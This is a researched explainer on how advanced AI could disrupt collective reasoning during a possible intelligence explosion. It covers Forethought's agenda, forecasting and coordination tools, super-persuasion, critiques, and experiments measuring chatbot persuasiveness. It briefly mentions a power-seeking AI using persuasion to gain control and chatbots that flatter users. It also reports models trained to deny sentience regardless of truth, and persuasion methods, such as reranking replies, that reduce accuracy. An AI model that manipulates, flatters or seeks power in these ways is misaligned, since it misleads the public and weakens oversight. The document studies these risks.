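# Epistemic disruption and AI tools for collective decision-making in preparation for an intelligence explosion

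## The intelligence explosion premise and the origins of the agenda

Artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up science and technology and leave governments, companies and voters with more hard choices and less time for each. It could also give them tools for making those choices, such as software that forecasts events, checks claims or helps rivals reach a deal. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has worked on how these two effects are connected. They argue that people should build the tools before the speed-up arrives, and they worry that propagandists and advertisers will use the same technology first.

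This agenda is based on the prediction of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI that can do research speeds up AI and other technology so much that decades of progress happen in a few years. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse set out the version most relevant here in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to a world with very advanced AI.

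### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology advances about as fast as skilled people can work on it, and the number of such people grows slowly. The amount of thinking that AI systems do grows far faster, because developers train better models, find cheaper ways to run them and keep buying chips. This growth adds little to science as a whole while AI can do only part of a researcher's job. Once AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires, total research effort would grow as fast as the amount of thinking AI does. They conclude that a hundred years of technological progress, at the last century's rate, would probably fit into ten.

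The argument does not depend on AI improving itself without limit. The paper gives roughly even odds that AI working on AI software would start a self-sustaining loop, with each generation of models designing its successor faster than the last. The loop could also die out if each generation found smaller improvements than the one before. The paper's cautious scenario leaves out the loop and assumes that developers can no longer make training runs bigger. It still produces more than a century of progress in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

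The obvious objection is that research involves more than thinking. Drug trials take time however intelligent their designers are, and laboratories need equipment and staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, but they offer several answers. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance rapidly even if particle physics did not advance at all. With thinking so abundant, it would be worth putting enormous effort into designing each experiment and learning more from old data. Investors would also have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories and eventually for robots to staff them. AI systems doing research would have advantages that no human has, such as expertise in many fields at once.

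The point about averages seems weaker than it first appears. If a century's worth of progress were concentrated in mathematics and software, governments would face different and perhaps fewer problems than they did in the last century, which produced atomic bombs and antibiotics. The other answers depend on how far thought can replace experiment, and nobody has yet seen science done with a vast surplus of thought and a shortage of experiments.

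Researchers disagree about the premise, both about when AI will be able to do most research and about what would happen next. Some people expect such AI soon but do not expect it to transform the world this quickly. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the gains from ever larger training runs could end, and that AI could matter about as much as the personal computer or the internet. In March 2025, they thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not this century and had a good chance of starting within a decade.

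By late 2026 specialists still disagreed on a date, but their estimates had recently moved earlier. Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's newsletter on 18 November 2026 that the evidence for earlier dates also makes an explosion more likely to happen at all, an implication he thought many people had missed. Forethought has done more than any other organisation to promote the premise, so this is one side's view. On the same day it released a podcast about the bottlenecks to an intelligence explosion inside a data centre.

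### Why human decisions become the bottleneck

To convey what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first test of an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, starts in October 1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later.

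The Cuban Missile Crisis then arrives in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. The real crisis, in October 1962, brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war over thirteen days. In the compressed version, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to do it.

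Robert F. Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations and doubted that a compressed crisis would have ended the same way. He wrote afterwards that if they had had only twenty-four hours to decide, the course they took would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". In the compressed crisis, the participants would have barely more than a day for everything. Kennedy was well placed to judge, but this is one participant's guess about events that never happened.

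MacAskill and Moorhouse use "asymmetric acceleration" to describe the problem that technology can speed up while the people responding to it cannot. A tenfold speed-up of everything would be harmless, because people would also think, talk and negotiate ten times faster, and history would take the same course on earlier dates. In their second thought experiment, the last century's technology arrives on its actual schedule, but every human being is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Inventors' results keep coming, but everyone who has to understand them, argue about them and regulate them has a tenth of the time.

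Institutions, like human brains, limit how quickly societies can adapt. Politicians hold office for terms of several years, and voters who regret a choice usually have to wait for the next election. Treaties can take years to negotiate. Societies also learn much by trial and error, often over a lifetime, as when a generation discovers how a new industry affects rivers or children and then regulates it. An intelligence explosion would leave little time for such learning. The acceleration would also be uneven within science, since fields that rely on reasoning and simulation would advance faster than those that depend on slow experiments.

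MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to relieve this pressure significantly, but they think limited human attention and institutional schedules would still slow decisions for as long as humans make them. They argue that fast progress brings a particular kind of difficulty, which people can prepare for, without claiming that it would be worse overall than slow progress.

That difficulty would arise even with less than a century of progress in a decade. Digital technology already changes faster than the laws and social norms meant to govern it, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem, and any large speed-up would widen the gap. Zershaaneh Qureshi, writing for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the change less dramatically, saying that people might have months for decisions that once played out over years. Readers could accept this even if they find the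 strongest forecast implausible.

### Epistemics and the tools for it

The agenda's central term is epistemics, meaning how people and institutions find out what is true and decide what to believe. A country's epistemics include its statistical office, its newspapers and the habits of people scrolling through news feeds. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden lists the processes that advanced AI would alter: discovering new facts, conducting research, making forecasts and spreading information. Finnveden considers these processes to be working well when whoever makes the important decisions has informed and unbiased beliefs that draw on as much evidence as is practical.

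Researchers outside this circle use similar language. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could make humanity worse at forming true beliefs, at reasoning, and at keeping the information in circulation reliable. Reliable information matters because even people who reason carefully will go wrong if nearly everything they read is false.

Epistemic disruption means large changes, good or bad, that advanced AI makes to individual and collective reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the good to outweigh the bad. They fear that AI will persuade people of falsehoods, that people will refuse to listen to arguments in response, that harmful ideologies will spread more easily, and that important discoveries will be ignored.

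As for the tools, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt drew up the usual classification in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). "Existential" refers here to threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Two of their groups are tools for collective decision-making:

- AI for epistemics, also called AI for human reasoning, helps people find out what is true. Forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers are the standard examples, and some researchers add AI that helps with moral and philosophical questions.
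- Coordination tools help parties deliberate, negotiate, or check that agreements are kept. An AI mediator might search thousands of possible deals for one that every side prefers to no deal. An AI inspector might confirm that a country is obeying an arms treaty without revealing its other secrets.

The two kinds of tool address different failures. Governments sometimes blunder because they misread the facts. At other times everyone understands the problem but nobody acts, because no party trusts the others to keep an agreement, and better forecasts would do little to help. AI advisers for officials, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to build, can draw on both kinds.

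Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also describe a group of tools aimed at specific dangers, including software that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous viruses and AI that automates AI safety research. These might save many lives, but they fall outside the category because they do not help a society make decisions.

### How the agenda took shape

The earliest work in this line focused on the danger and said little about tools for collective decision-making. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked what would happen if software for changing people's minds improved faster than people's defences against it. Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and expected a modest decline in public reasoning, spread over years, but thought even this would be serious, because a society that reasons worse is also worse at noticing and solving its other problems, including the risks of AI.

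A year later, in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes asked whether such software was feasible. Barnes found little evidence that anyone could change political views cheaply through brief contact, and thought people had probably evolved to be hard for strangers to manipulate. Friends and partners do seem to shape opinions, but their influence is limited by the time they can spend with each person. AI companions and assistants would remove that limit. Barnes gave companions and assistants each a 30 per cent chance of being technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, but called the numbers "very made-up". Barnes also estimated that persuasion as a threat in its own right was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

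Finnveden then proposed projects to address this worry. Forethought's *Project ideas*, first published in January 2024, called for improving AI at forecasting and philosophy, founding organisations that could earn a reputation for honest AI-based analysis, and campaigning for laws against harmful persuasion. The hopeful part of the agenda dates from about this time. Finnveden suggested that AI might become a more honest investigator than most humans, and that researchers could check this by testing it on questions whose answers it had never seen.

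Finnveden's August 2024 essay added ideas about what to aim for. One was asymmetric persuasion, the degree to which AI is better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. Another was a distinction between AI that helps people understand and predict the world and AI that helps them build new technology. The essay also argued that early choices tend to shape later ones (path dependence), so a bad start is hard to correct because people with poor epistemics may be unable to tell which methods would improve them. Finnveden argued that people worried mainly about AI seizing power should care about epistemics too, because hardly anyone in power wants that outcome and it would therefore most likely result from misjudgement. Finnveden's own estimate of the risk would more than halve if people could be relied on to judge it reasonably.

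The two Forethought papers appeared three days apart in March 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse listed epistemic disruption in the larger forecast as one of many "grand challenges", alongside new weapons and extreme concentrations of power. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt classified the tools and made an argument based on differential technology development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. They argued that when AI is advancing quickly, bringing a tool forward by a few months could be enough to reverse the order.

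In September 2025, 80,000 Hours published Qureshi's profile *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, which introduced the idea to people choosing careers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had wanted perhaps 30 per cent of everyone working on existential risk to move into the area at once. 80,000 Hours was more cautious, calling the field immature and suggesting a few hundred people.

These documents agree a good deal, but their ideas were not developed independently. Barnes and Finnveden both credit many of their ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman, and the 80,000 Hours profile draws extensively on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's paper.

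After a series of design sketches for particular tools early in 2026, Forethought published three essays that April. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, by Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, considered what happens once AI does most of the work of building the tools. Writing the software would then be easy, but computing power, users' trust, and ground truth (an independent answer against which to score a tool's output) would be scarce. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published four days later, warned that coordination technology that helps nations avoid wars can also help a small group conspire against everyone else, and argued that developers should therefore choose which coordination tools to speed up. *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, by Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, followed on 12 April. It returned to the question Kokotajlo had raised of how AI might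 damage a society's reasoning, and also considered how AI might improve it.

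## What epistemic disruption is and how it could happen

Epistemic disruption is a change in how people arrive at beliefs. AI would cause it by changing which sources people trust, how they check a claim, or whether they listen to opponents at all. The change could also be an improvement, such as voters coming to rely on forecasts that usually turn out right. A single false belief does not count, even if millions of people hold it and an AI system wrote the article that misled them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the disruption to come through persuasion, fact-checking, forecasting and arguments that AI systems produce themselves.

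### What the term leaves out

Epistemic disruption can occur without misinformation, which is false or misleading content. Suppose an AI system discovers that a common food additive causes infertility. Its owners publish sound evidence, but the public has learned to ignore anything AI produces, so society fails to act on a true and urgent finding even though nobody has lied. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts propaganda and censorship, which work in ways people can identify, with a gradual "epistemic erosion" that many uses of AI contribute to but no single use is responsible for.

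Ordinary information overload is more similar to epistemic disruption. A civil servant with ten thousand unread reports can still judge whichever one she opens. Epistemic disruption makes it harder for her to judge that report, because it may be a convincing fake or because she no longer believes she could tell. Overload can contribute to disruption. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists an "epistemic flood" among the ways AI could impair democratic institutions, along with changes in how easy it is to take part in public life. An agency that receives a million AI-written letters about a proposed rule may no longer be able to tell what citizens want.

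Loss of control to AI, or AI takeover, means that AI systems with goals of their own gain power over humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat it as a separate grand challenge. Epistemic disruption could happen even if AI systems do what they are told, for example when they serve an advertiser or a ministry of information. One problem could still lead to the other, since an AI system seeking power could use persuasion to get it, and a confused public would be slower to notice the attempt.

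### Four kinds of damage

Super-persuasion is AI persuasion well beyond what skilled humans achieve, and it can be used for both true and false claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect money to drive its development. They put annual spending on propaganda at perhaps ten billion dollars and on digital advertising at hundreds of billions. Advertisers can try many versions of a message, quickly see which one people respond to best, and keep it. With AI writing the versions, anyone could have the equivalent of a large team of lawyers, lobbyists and marketers working for any claim, however wild.

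Tobacco companies had to pay publicists and find scientists willing to cast doubt on the medical evidence against smoking. A company with super-persuasive AI could use it to correspond patiently with every smoker about that smoker's particular worries. *Believe Me*, a newsletter essay, describes experiments in which AI systems have already outperformed elite debaters and professional fundraisers, although humans caught up when the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed. Advertising may be a poor way to train more persuasive AI, because a click reveals little about what someone will believe a year later.

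Persuasive AI could also distort a debate without changing many people's minds directly. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna considers some of the worries overblown but fears that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political issues. Someone who has heard the best arguments from only one side can reason carefully and still reach the conclusion that side wants.

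People could also fail in the opposite way, by becoming too hard to persuade. Once they know that AI can argue well for anything, they may stop changing their minds in response to arguments. Deepfakes, which are AI-made images and recordings of events that never happened, already give people a reason to distrust what they see. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people can protect themselves by doubting images from sources they do not recognise. This does little harm when a trusted photographer recorded the same event. But if the only video of a massacre comes from an unknown villager, people will doubt it as much as they would a fake.

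Such distrust can be reasonable. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, considers a world full of AI that is extremely persuasive but not reliably truthful. In that world, the fact that an argument is convincing would be little evidence that its conclusion is true, because a false conclusion could have come with an equally convincing argument. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to stop relying on one's evidence that is not evidence for the opposite view. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a further stage, "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people find it so hard to check claims that they give up looking for the truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the pace of an intelligence explosion would make it harder for officials to choose between conflicting advice from AI systems, even if much of the advice were accurate.

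Super-persuasion and stubbornness call for opposite remedies. A government that feared super-persuasion might teach citizens to be suspicious of compelling arguments from strangers. One that feared stubbornness would ask them to hear arguments out, which would give manipulators a larger audience. If a public campaign halved the chance that people accept any argument written by AI, it would halve the number persuaded by AI-written falsehoods, but also the number persuaded by accurate AI-written warnings about an epidemic.

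To reduce both errors at once, people need help telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that AI agents could provide an "epistemic backstop" against some kinds of manipulation, though people would have to trust the agent first. Without such help, the right amount of blanket distrust depends on how much better AI is at arguing for true claims than for false ones.

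Viral ideologies can spread without a sponsor because believers pass them on. The false story that Jews murdered Christians to use their blood in rituals lasted for centuries, and belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Followers of some belief systems learn to ignore or reinterpret contrary evidence, which helps the beliefs persist. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people could use AI to search for ideas with these properties, faster than anyone could correct them. They also suspect that the need to survive has limited how badly wrong people can be, and that this limit will weaken as machines meet more of people's needs. The witch trials are a reason to doubt that the limit is strong, since most people in early modern Europe lived close to subsistence, and this did little to correct a belief that harmed others rather than those who held it.

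The last danger on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list is that society will ignore important new truths. Heliocentrism and the theory of evolution upset the social order of their day, and AI research might produce several ideas of similar importance within a few years. Taking them seriously could be destabilising, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think the biggest risk may be that people will not take them seriously enough. Institutions move slowly, and some people have a stake in the old methods. Many of the discoveries would also come from AI, and stubbornness about accepting them would make matters worse.

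MacAskill and Moorhouse's discussion of AI welfare suggests how this might happen. Suppose researchers found strong evidence that some AI systems can suffer. The companies that own those systems would lose money if the public accepted that evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect commercial pressure on developers to train AI to deny being sentient in any morally relevant way, whether or not that is true. The public would then have to weigh the evidence against the systems' own denials. Highly persuasive AI would benefit society in this situation, as long as it argued for what the evidence showed.

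### Accident and sabotage

In Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar sort the damage by whether anyone intends it. Much of it could be accidental. The world may become too fast and complicated to follow, even with the best AI tools. As AI systems write and pass on more of what people read, ideas will change and compete faster, and attention-grabbing ideas may crowd out true ones. In fields where checking is hard, AI could produce large amounts of plausible but wrong material without making the errors easier to find. Fear could cloud people's thinking during a crisis. People might also lose the habit of thinking for themselves, trust poor tools too much, or withdraw into information bubbles filtered by their AI systems.

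Deliberate sabotage includes propaganda that AI tailors to each reader, and AI assistants or companions that their makers have slightly biased. Saboteurs could also do harm without promoting any particular belief. For example, they could attack the reputation of institutions that help people understand events, hide an important fact in technical language, or publish so many readable reports on other subjects that nobody notices the fact. Governments could use AI to monitor private messages and punish people for unwelcome opinions, which would discourage others from exploring those opinions.

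Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar expect some of this because powerful actors have tried it before. Besides the tobacco lobby, they mention Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, campaigns to cast doubt on climate science, and CIA operations to spread confusion. AI would give such actors a new advantage if most people learned about the world through a few AI systems, since changing those systems is easier than influencing millions of people separately.

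The two categories overlap. A company might use its own profits as a signal when training a model and never ask how this biases the model's answers. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes a case that combines both, an apparently invented disease called "bixonimania". The disease first appeared in preprints, papers released before peer review, under the name of a researcher who does not exist. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT repeated it as real, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output, without anyone having to persuade them.

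The right remedy still depends on whether the disruption is deliberate. If a chatbot repeats errors by accident, its developers can measure and reduce them. A saboteur will look for a way around the fix and may also attack the fact-checkers.

### The feedback argument

Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar think AI could make collective reasoning much better or much worse than it has ever been. Their argument has four premises:

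1. People with good information and tools are better at recognising what else would help them reason, so good reasoning tends to improve.
2. Bad reasoning hides the need for better tools, as Finnveden had already argued, especially if someone is working to keep people misled.
3. AI adds loops of its own. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. The behaviour of early systems also shapes what users expect and what they will pay for.
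4. AI weakens the forces that have pulled societies back from extremes.

One of those forces is the need for human effort. A regime that distorts the truth needs willing helpers, and the more it distorts, the more opposition it provokes and the harder helpers are to find. Good reasoning takes effort too, and people have less incentive to protect it when everything seems to be working. Automated labour would let either distortion or good reasoning continue with little human effort. Another force is adaptation. Liars become subtler when the public gets better at spotting lies, and people invent new ways to establish the truth when trust breaks down. But AI could change people's surroundings faster than they can adapt.

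The premises establish the direction of the feedback loops' effects but not their strength. Suppose better tools improve a society's reasoning by ten points, which leads people to choose further tools worth five points, then two and a half. If the gains keep halving, the total never exceeds twenty points. If each round instead added more than the one before, small initial differences would become enormous. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar don't estimate which case is closer to the truth, so they have shown that "much better or much worse" is plausible, but not that it is likely.

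Bixonimania shows how such a loop could start, because the papers that repeated it could become training data for the next chatbots. In this case, people found out that the disease was invented, but Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar expect that kind of correction to weaken. Yang and colleagues report that feedback between people and AI systems, and among AI systems, is already making ideas more alike. That is evidence for a loop, but ideas can become more alike without becoming less accurate.

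There are limits to how much AI could improve or damage people's understanding. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar concede that even excellent tools cannot remove all uncertainty about the future, though they see a lot of room for improvement before that matters. They also concede that people are not infinitely suggestible, and can compare what they hear with their own experience or with what people in other countries say. AI might cut them off from both. These checks also work better on some subjects than others. A government would struggle to convince people that the lights are on during a power cut, but few citizens can check whether a new AI model is safe. Many decisions in an intelligence explosion would depend on claims that few people could check.

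Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar also suspect that downward spirals may be easier to start than upward ones. In their bad case, people end up in AI-filtered bubbles before regulators react. In their good case, readers begin tracing claims to their origin. Politicians respond with subtler language, but readers are still better off because origins are hard to fake. The good outcome depends on a technology that favours defenders, whereas slow institutions are enough for the bad one. They say they have not explored this question deeply.

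Their historical evidence is thin and takes up only a few sentences. They cite the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of good reasoning that reinforced itself. Their examples of bad reasoning that did the same are cults that move members into shared housing and cut them off from doubting relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as proof of a conspiracy. These cases suggest that self-reinforcing loops exist, but they are weaker evidence that a whole society can end up at one extreme. A cult has to isolate its members because the people around it still reason normally. Early modern Europe produced the Scientific Revolution while its courts were executing witches, so a good loop and a bad one ran in the same societies for generations.

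Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union support the argument better than the cults do because they distorted public reasoning across entire countries. Foreign armies ended the Nazi regime, and the Soviet Union lasted about seventy years. If self-correction took that long with human censors and informers, it might take longer in a state that automates their work.

A reader who commented on *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* (the essay's title on the forum LessWrong) raised a different doubt about the hopeful half of the argument. The commenter argued that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get, as in mathematics, programming and manipulating people, and that philosophy, long-term strategy and economics lack such feedback. The commenter found that AI still could not give a trustworthy verdict on a paper in an unfamiliar field, and saw almost no progress on this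 while mathematics and coding improved rapidly. Another reader expected models to catch up as they get better at monitoring their own reasoning. If the first reader is right, people will have powerful tools for persuasion well before they have good tools for judging the hardest questions, and any loop will start from a bad position.

### The epistemic collapse critique

The online essay *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* argues that MacAskill and Moorhouse are too optimistic about AI's overall effect on reasoning. It accepts all four kinds of damage but says "disruption" suggests turbulence people can manage, whereas the likely result is a systemic breakdown in how humanity decides what is true.

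The critic mainly objects that the proposed tools presuppose standards people would no longer share. Community notes, which users of the social network X write to correct misleading posts, seem to work because people who disagree about facts still mostly agree on what counts as evidence. An AI forecaster needs a track record, and there would be little time to build one. Moral or political advice from AI helps only people who can tell wisdom from manipulation. The critic imagines that some people would believe everything AI told them, others would reject it all, and most would swing between the two. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that competition will favour honest models because users will prefer them. The critic replies that social media companies already reward engagement over truth, and that chatbots that flatter their users are a serious problem today.

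*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) offers a possible mechanism for part of this. Public debate about whether machines are persons may loosen people's long-held assumptions, which may make them more likely to hand over their judgement to a chatbot after a few remarkable conversations. This is still a hypothesis, but it suggests that public and private confusion could make each other worse.

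Moorhouse, commenting as finm, replied that experts already dispute the nature of causality and consciousness, and that this rarely matters to someone trying to understand American politics. He also noted that people defer to others on most questions and can inspect a source's reasoning if they make the effort. He added that people tend to hold wild views mainly where mistakes have few consequences for them, so someone might be wrong about the age of the Earth all their life but would soon learn which side of the road to drive on.

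That last point is less reassuring than it looks. In the paper, he and MacAskill worry that practical consequences will do less to correct people's beliefs once AI provides for their needs. And a voter who is wrong about how to govern AI suffers almost no personal harm from the mistake, however much such mistakes harm society. The critic also replied that enhanced humans might come to think in ways others could not follow and build a society others could not use.

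Moorhouse has the stronger argument about shared standards, at least for some tools. A creationist and a biologist can agree on who won an election, so both can check whether a forecaster predicted it. They cannot check advice on ethics that way, so the critic's objection holds there. The critic has since called much of the essay's language "overly dramatic", and has 30 per cent confidence in its specific claims but 70 per cent in some form of collapse during an intelligence explosion. In a March 2026 update, the critic adds that societies would probably avoid collapse if they built the tools in Forethought's design sketches, but considers it far from certain that they could. The critic thereby gives up much of the objection that tools cannot work without shared standards. The remaining disagreement is about whether people will build and use the tools.

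### Whether people want the truth

Another comment on the LessWrong version of Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar's essay describes good collective reasoning as roughly the product of how willing people are to try to understand and how able they are to do it. AI can greatly increase ability by taking over the clerical work of tracing claims and collecting the arguments for and against them. But motivation may be most of the task. People often say and believe things to show loyalty to a group, and they do so more when they feel threatened or when the truth is hard to find. Manipulators can exploit this by exaggerating threats or producing so much noise that people correctly conclude they cannot tell what is true.

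If the two factors multiply, excellent tools will achieve almost nothing among people who do not want to know the truth. This is consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's account of fact-checking, which observes that scientific evidence is usually easy to find and that people can keep a political view after accepting a correction to one of the facts behind it. But multiplication does not make motivation the more important factor. That depends on which factor is in shorter supply, and the commenter does not measure this. The factors also affect each other. If checking a claim took two seconds instead of an afternoon, more people might do it, and a politician might expect to be caught making a false claim.

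The objection applies most strongly to mass opinion. Officials and executives often have more reason to want accurate answers, because they bear some of the consequences of a mistake. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that government officials, who can already get advice from impartial experts, choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology.

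## How persuasive AI is, as measured in experiments

Super-persuasion is the easiest to study directly of the four kinds of damage that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, because researchers can pay people to talk with a chatbot and see whether they change their minds. Researchers have done this with roughly a hundred thousand people, and the chatbots were good at changing their minds. It is much less certain that chatbots would be as persuasive with people who aren't paid to listen.

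### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to talk with a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group, which might chat with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the first group's final ratings average 58 and the control group's average 50, the researchers estimate that the argument raised agreement by 8 points on average.

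Political scientists now favour asking participants the same questions before and after an attempt to persuade them, as in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, because comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones makes small effects easier to detect. But participants may guess what the researchers hope to see, and some may change their answers to please them. Contacting participants again months later reduces this problem, since few would still be trying to please the researchers, and also shows whether the new opinion lasted.

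An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone changed their view a little, or that one person in ten moved by 80 points and nobody else moved. Some researchers therefore also count how many opponents became supporters. Others measure behaviour, for example by giving participants a small bonus and letting them donate part of it to charity.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* later that year, is the largest of these studies. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The typical set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect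 of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

The main aim of the experiments was to find out what would make future models more persuasive. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, about equal in size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

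Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed only at persuasion. They trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the open-source models but only about 0.6 to the commercial ones. A version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop gained the most, rising from about 6 points to 9 and matching the older GPT-4o. A propagandist would therefore not need access to a leading company's model.

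Instructions also affected how persuasive a model was. A model told to rely on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for one told just to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that psychologists and campaigners favour did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out with questions and personal stories.

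Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. The models had each participant's opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. This is evidence against the common fear of AI propaganda tailored to each reader, though an assistant with years of someone's private conversations would have far more information about them.

The methods that most increased persuasion also made the models less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it followed the instruction to use facts. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining every effective method would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start, and that about 30 per cent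 of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to result from making so many claims. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, and David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, told Science News that a chatbot asked for enough facts eventually runs out of good ones.

### Voters and candidates

People may be easy to persuade on policy questions, because many have never thought hard about them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views of candidates during real election campaigns. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew it would try to persuade them.

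*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about 10 points. The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Few Americans were undecided about Trump, so these differences suggest that chatbots can move people more when their opinions are less settled.

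About a third of the chatbots' effect on voters remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). But few people moved far enough to change their vote. For example, someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means full support for Harris would still vote for Trump.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

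### Debate champions and canvassers

Advertisements are a low standard for comparison because they change few people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions.

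The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions they expected to argue best. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and recruited roughly the top tenth. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
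| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the questions | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | About three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further eight hours with an AI coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | About 13 points |

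The coaching tool let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The highest estimated effect for any human persuader was 9.9 points. Among people who began as opponents, 48 per cent of those who talked with AI became supporters, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

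AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People speak several times faster than these debaters typed, so the AI's lead might be smaller face to face, but nobody has tested this with debaters this skilled.

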